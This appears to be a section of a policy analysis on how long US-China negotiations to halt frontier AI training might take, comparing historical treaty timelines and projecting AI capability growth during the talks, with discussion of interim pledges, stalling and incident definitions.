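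Trump and Xi's November agreement on military AI shows how narrow such pledges can be. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (2026). A pledge to stop training would directly affect that competition. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Finding an occasion to make a pledge would be easier than agreeing on one, since the two presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

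The lower figure for a treaty among a few states assumes a mandate within a month, as after Chernobyl, a month to assemble the delegations, and nine months of talks, as before the Montreal Protocol. The higher figure adds the seven months between the missile crisis and the announcement of the Moscow talks to the full 30 months from the Vienna resolution to the Montreal Protocol. The table omits a stage that might also be needed, in which the United States settles its position with its allies before approaching China. Guest thought this was the most feasible route because China would not want an agreement that left out American allies able to build advanced AI.

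The estimates for a wide treaty use the 31 months it took to negotiate the comprehensive test ban and the 40 months it took to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. The tobacco convention then took 21 months to enter into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months from signature. Chemical weapons inspectors began work soon after that convention took effect, so the lower estimate adds no time for inspections to start. The comprehensive test ban has never entered into force, so there is no safe upper limit.

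Several of these intervals come from negotiations that had prior text, and they therefore understate the time needed without one.

| Interval | Case | Prior text | Too short for talks without a text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month to mandate | Chernobyl | IAEA guidelines | Yes, because the mandate could refer to the guidelines |
| 7 months to mandate | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Draft of August 1962 | Probably |
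| 9 months of sessions | Montreal Protocol | Framework convention without limits | Somewhat |
| 30 months from mandate to text | Montreal Protocol | Framework convention without limits | Somewhat |
| 3 months to entry into force | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Draft of August 1962 | Possibly, because officials had known the terms for a year |
| 22 months to mandate | Pandemic Agreement | None | No |
| 31 months of talks | Comprehensive test ban | Earlier drafts and decades of technical work | Yes |
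| 40 months from mandate to text | Pandemic Agreement | None | Yes, because the annex was unfinished |

WHO's members waited 14 months for a first draft, which is longer than the low estimate for negotiating an entire small treaty. Negotiators of an AI halt would probably have a shorter wait, because they could consult published proposals such as the one by Scher and colleagues, but these would save little bargaining time.

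Guest's four years to signature is longer than the high estimate for a small treaty and falls in the middle of the range for a wide one. Part of the difference comes from the safeguards agreements. The historical cases also skew toward shorter negotiations, because most are well-known treaties that followed a crisis and succeeded. Two to three years is a reasonable central estimate for a small treaty that starts without a text, though one more slow case could easily shift it by a year.

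Few observers expect governments to begin with a broad treaty. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus decision-making could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. It also judges that no existing international institution yet seems well suited to handling a global AI crisis. A broad treaty might therefore take years and still set weak limits.

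### How far AI would advance during the talks

Unless governments stopped training first, AI systems would keep improving while diplomats negotiated. One common measure of their progress is the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months, down from an earlier rate of every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar figure. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included.

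If a negotiation lasts t months and the doubling time is d months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). Over nine months with a doubling time of four, there are 2.25 doublings:

2^(9/4) = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8

If a system could do 12-hour tasks when the talks opened, its successor could do 57-hour tasks, or more than a week of full-time work, by the time they closed. The 57-hour figure depends a good deal on the doubling time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks alone fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

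| Time since the shock | Doubling every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (fastest pledge) | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 months (slower pledge) | 4 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 9 months | 4.8 times | 3.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 11 months (fastest small treaty) | 6.7 times | 5.1 times | 2.6 times |

This growth would complicate the negotiations as well as threaten public safety. Negotiators might set a training limit in the first month that no longer suited the systems in use by the time ministers signed, and delegations would be tempted to reopen it. An adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would remove the need to do so.

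Over Guest's four years, the same formula gives 12 doublings, a factor of 4,096. Tasks of 12 hours would grow to about 49,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since AISI fitted its curve to past results and warns that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of those. Extending the curve to tasks that take years would go far beyond anything AISI has tested. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

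The pace of AI development keeps changing. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to the company's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

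If AI continues to speed up AI research, a four-year negotiation could end after the event it was meant to prevent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until recently, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly because of METR's findings and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

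Progress could also slow down. Anthropic lists several possible causes, including diminishing returns from larger training runs and shortages of chips or electricity, but considers a stall unlikely. Ramez Naam argues that the fast forecasts already overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than in tests. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completed 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the test results implied. His evidence reflects ordinary work better than a benchmark does, but he has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up.

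Negotiators can use the trend to plan about a year ahead. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident. Beyond that, governments cannot know whether systems will have improved tenfold or a thousandfold, and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate has to work in either case.

### Stopping first and writing later

Governments can stop an activity before they finish negotiating a treaty on it. The nuclear powers suspended their tests in 1958, on the day they began talks, and the moratorium lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors. Guest thought countries negotiating an AI agreement might put some of its measures into effect during the talks to show good faith. He also thought there was at least a 40 per cent chance that any agreement would start as something less formal than a treaty.

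For AI, the two presidents could each announce that no company or agency under their control would start a training run above a stated size while talks continued. They could do this in a short joint statement or in separate statements issued at the same time. Neither would need to ratify anything, although each would need legal power at home to make companies comply. They could leave out most of the treaty's difficult questions, but they would still have to choose a limit on training, which may be the hardest number in the agreement to settle.

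Two years of talks would be much less dangerous if training had stopped than if each side kept building stronger systems. A pledge made two to eight months after the shock would end 36 to 42 months after the shock if it lasted as long as the test moratorium. The slowest small treaty would have an agreed text at about that time, and the fastest would have had its first inspectors well before then.

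An AI pledge would probably be more fragile than the moratorium, because states could detect most nuclear tests from a distance but have no comparable way to detect a training run in another country's data centre. Governments could strengthen the pledge with a list of their largest data centres, a fixed end date and a promise of several months' notice before resuming. Each addition would take time to negotiate, and adding many would amount to negotiating the treaty itself.

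A pause can also remove the pressure to finish. The Geneva negotiators had almost three years without tests and did not complete their treaty. An end date would help, since both governments would know that training would resume if they failed to agree. But the side that expected to gain more from resuming could wait for that date.

The idea of slowing down together has some support in Washington. Before the first AI dialogue in September, the Center for American Progress (2026), a research institute there, wrote that nobody should expect the meeting to produce a treaty, but it urged the two sides to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Such a discussion could prepare a pledge even if neither government wanted to draft a treaty.

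### What could make the talks faster or slower

Frightened governments might negotiate faster than any in the historical record. The leaders in the Cuban crisis feared nuclear war, but the immediate danger had passed by the time they turned to the test ban. An AI danger could keep growing during the talks, which has no close parallel in the earlier negotiations. Guest reduced his estimate to allow for faster talks, but he also thought that governments eager to reduce the risk might still go slowly while they learned which safety measures worked.

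Fear would save the most time by shortening the gaps between negotiating sessions. Delegates spent most of the nine months before the Montreal Protocol at home between sessions. If they had met continuously, they might have finished in two or three months, which would cut the low estimate for a small AI treaty from 11 months to about five. But governments used those gaps to change their positions. Reagan settled the American position in June 1987, after three negotiating sessions, so delegates who kept negotiating in May would have had no new instructions. Even a terrified government would also have to recruit inspectors and get them into data centres.

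A delegation could use AI to produce a complete draft in an afternoon, compare the proposals of many governments or check that two articles define a term in the same way. With this help, WHO's members might have saved most of the 14 months before their zero draft, but probably not the 26 months of bargaining that followed. The Chinese and American delegations might also distrust a text about limits on AI if a system built by a company in the other country had written it. Each side would then have its own people read every line.

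Stalling is a more serious problem, because a government that expects its position to improve has a reason to keep talking without agreeing. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes the Taiwanese analyst Kuo Yu-jen as saying that Beijing's goal in the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out". He was speaking of the summits in general, including trade, and did not claim that China was stalling on AI. The United States could also gain from delay if American companies are ahead and training continues during the talks, since each month would let them extend their lead.

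Stopping before the talks would remove this advantage, provided that both sides really stopped. If only one did, the other would gain by prolonging the talks. Governments could instead set a deadline, as the Vienna conference did for the Montreal Protocol, but WHO's members missed theirs by almost a year without any serious penalty. Both governments would be exposed to the danger while they stalled, and that is probably a better protection against delay. But it would not deter a government that thinks its rival is exaggerating the danger.

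The two governments might not agree that there had been a crisis. Guest estimated that if American officials became alarmed about extreme risks, there was about a 70 per cent chance that Chinese officials would follow within a year. That leaves about a 30 per cent chance that the mandate alone would take more than a year, unless the United States could offer China something else in return for joining. Guest thought such an offer might work, so alarm in one country could be enough.

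An inquiry might bring the two sides closer, but it would take time. The American and British inquiries into the *Titanic* took about three and a half months, and both governments could question the surviving crew. After an AI incident, a government might refuse to share its companies' computer logs with a rival.

Governments could reduce this delay by deciding beforehand what counts as a serious incident. GCSP proposes a standard definition that includes the theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report such an incident. The two governments could then agree within days that a serious incident had occurred, though they might still argue about whether it justified a halt.
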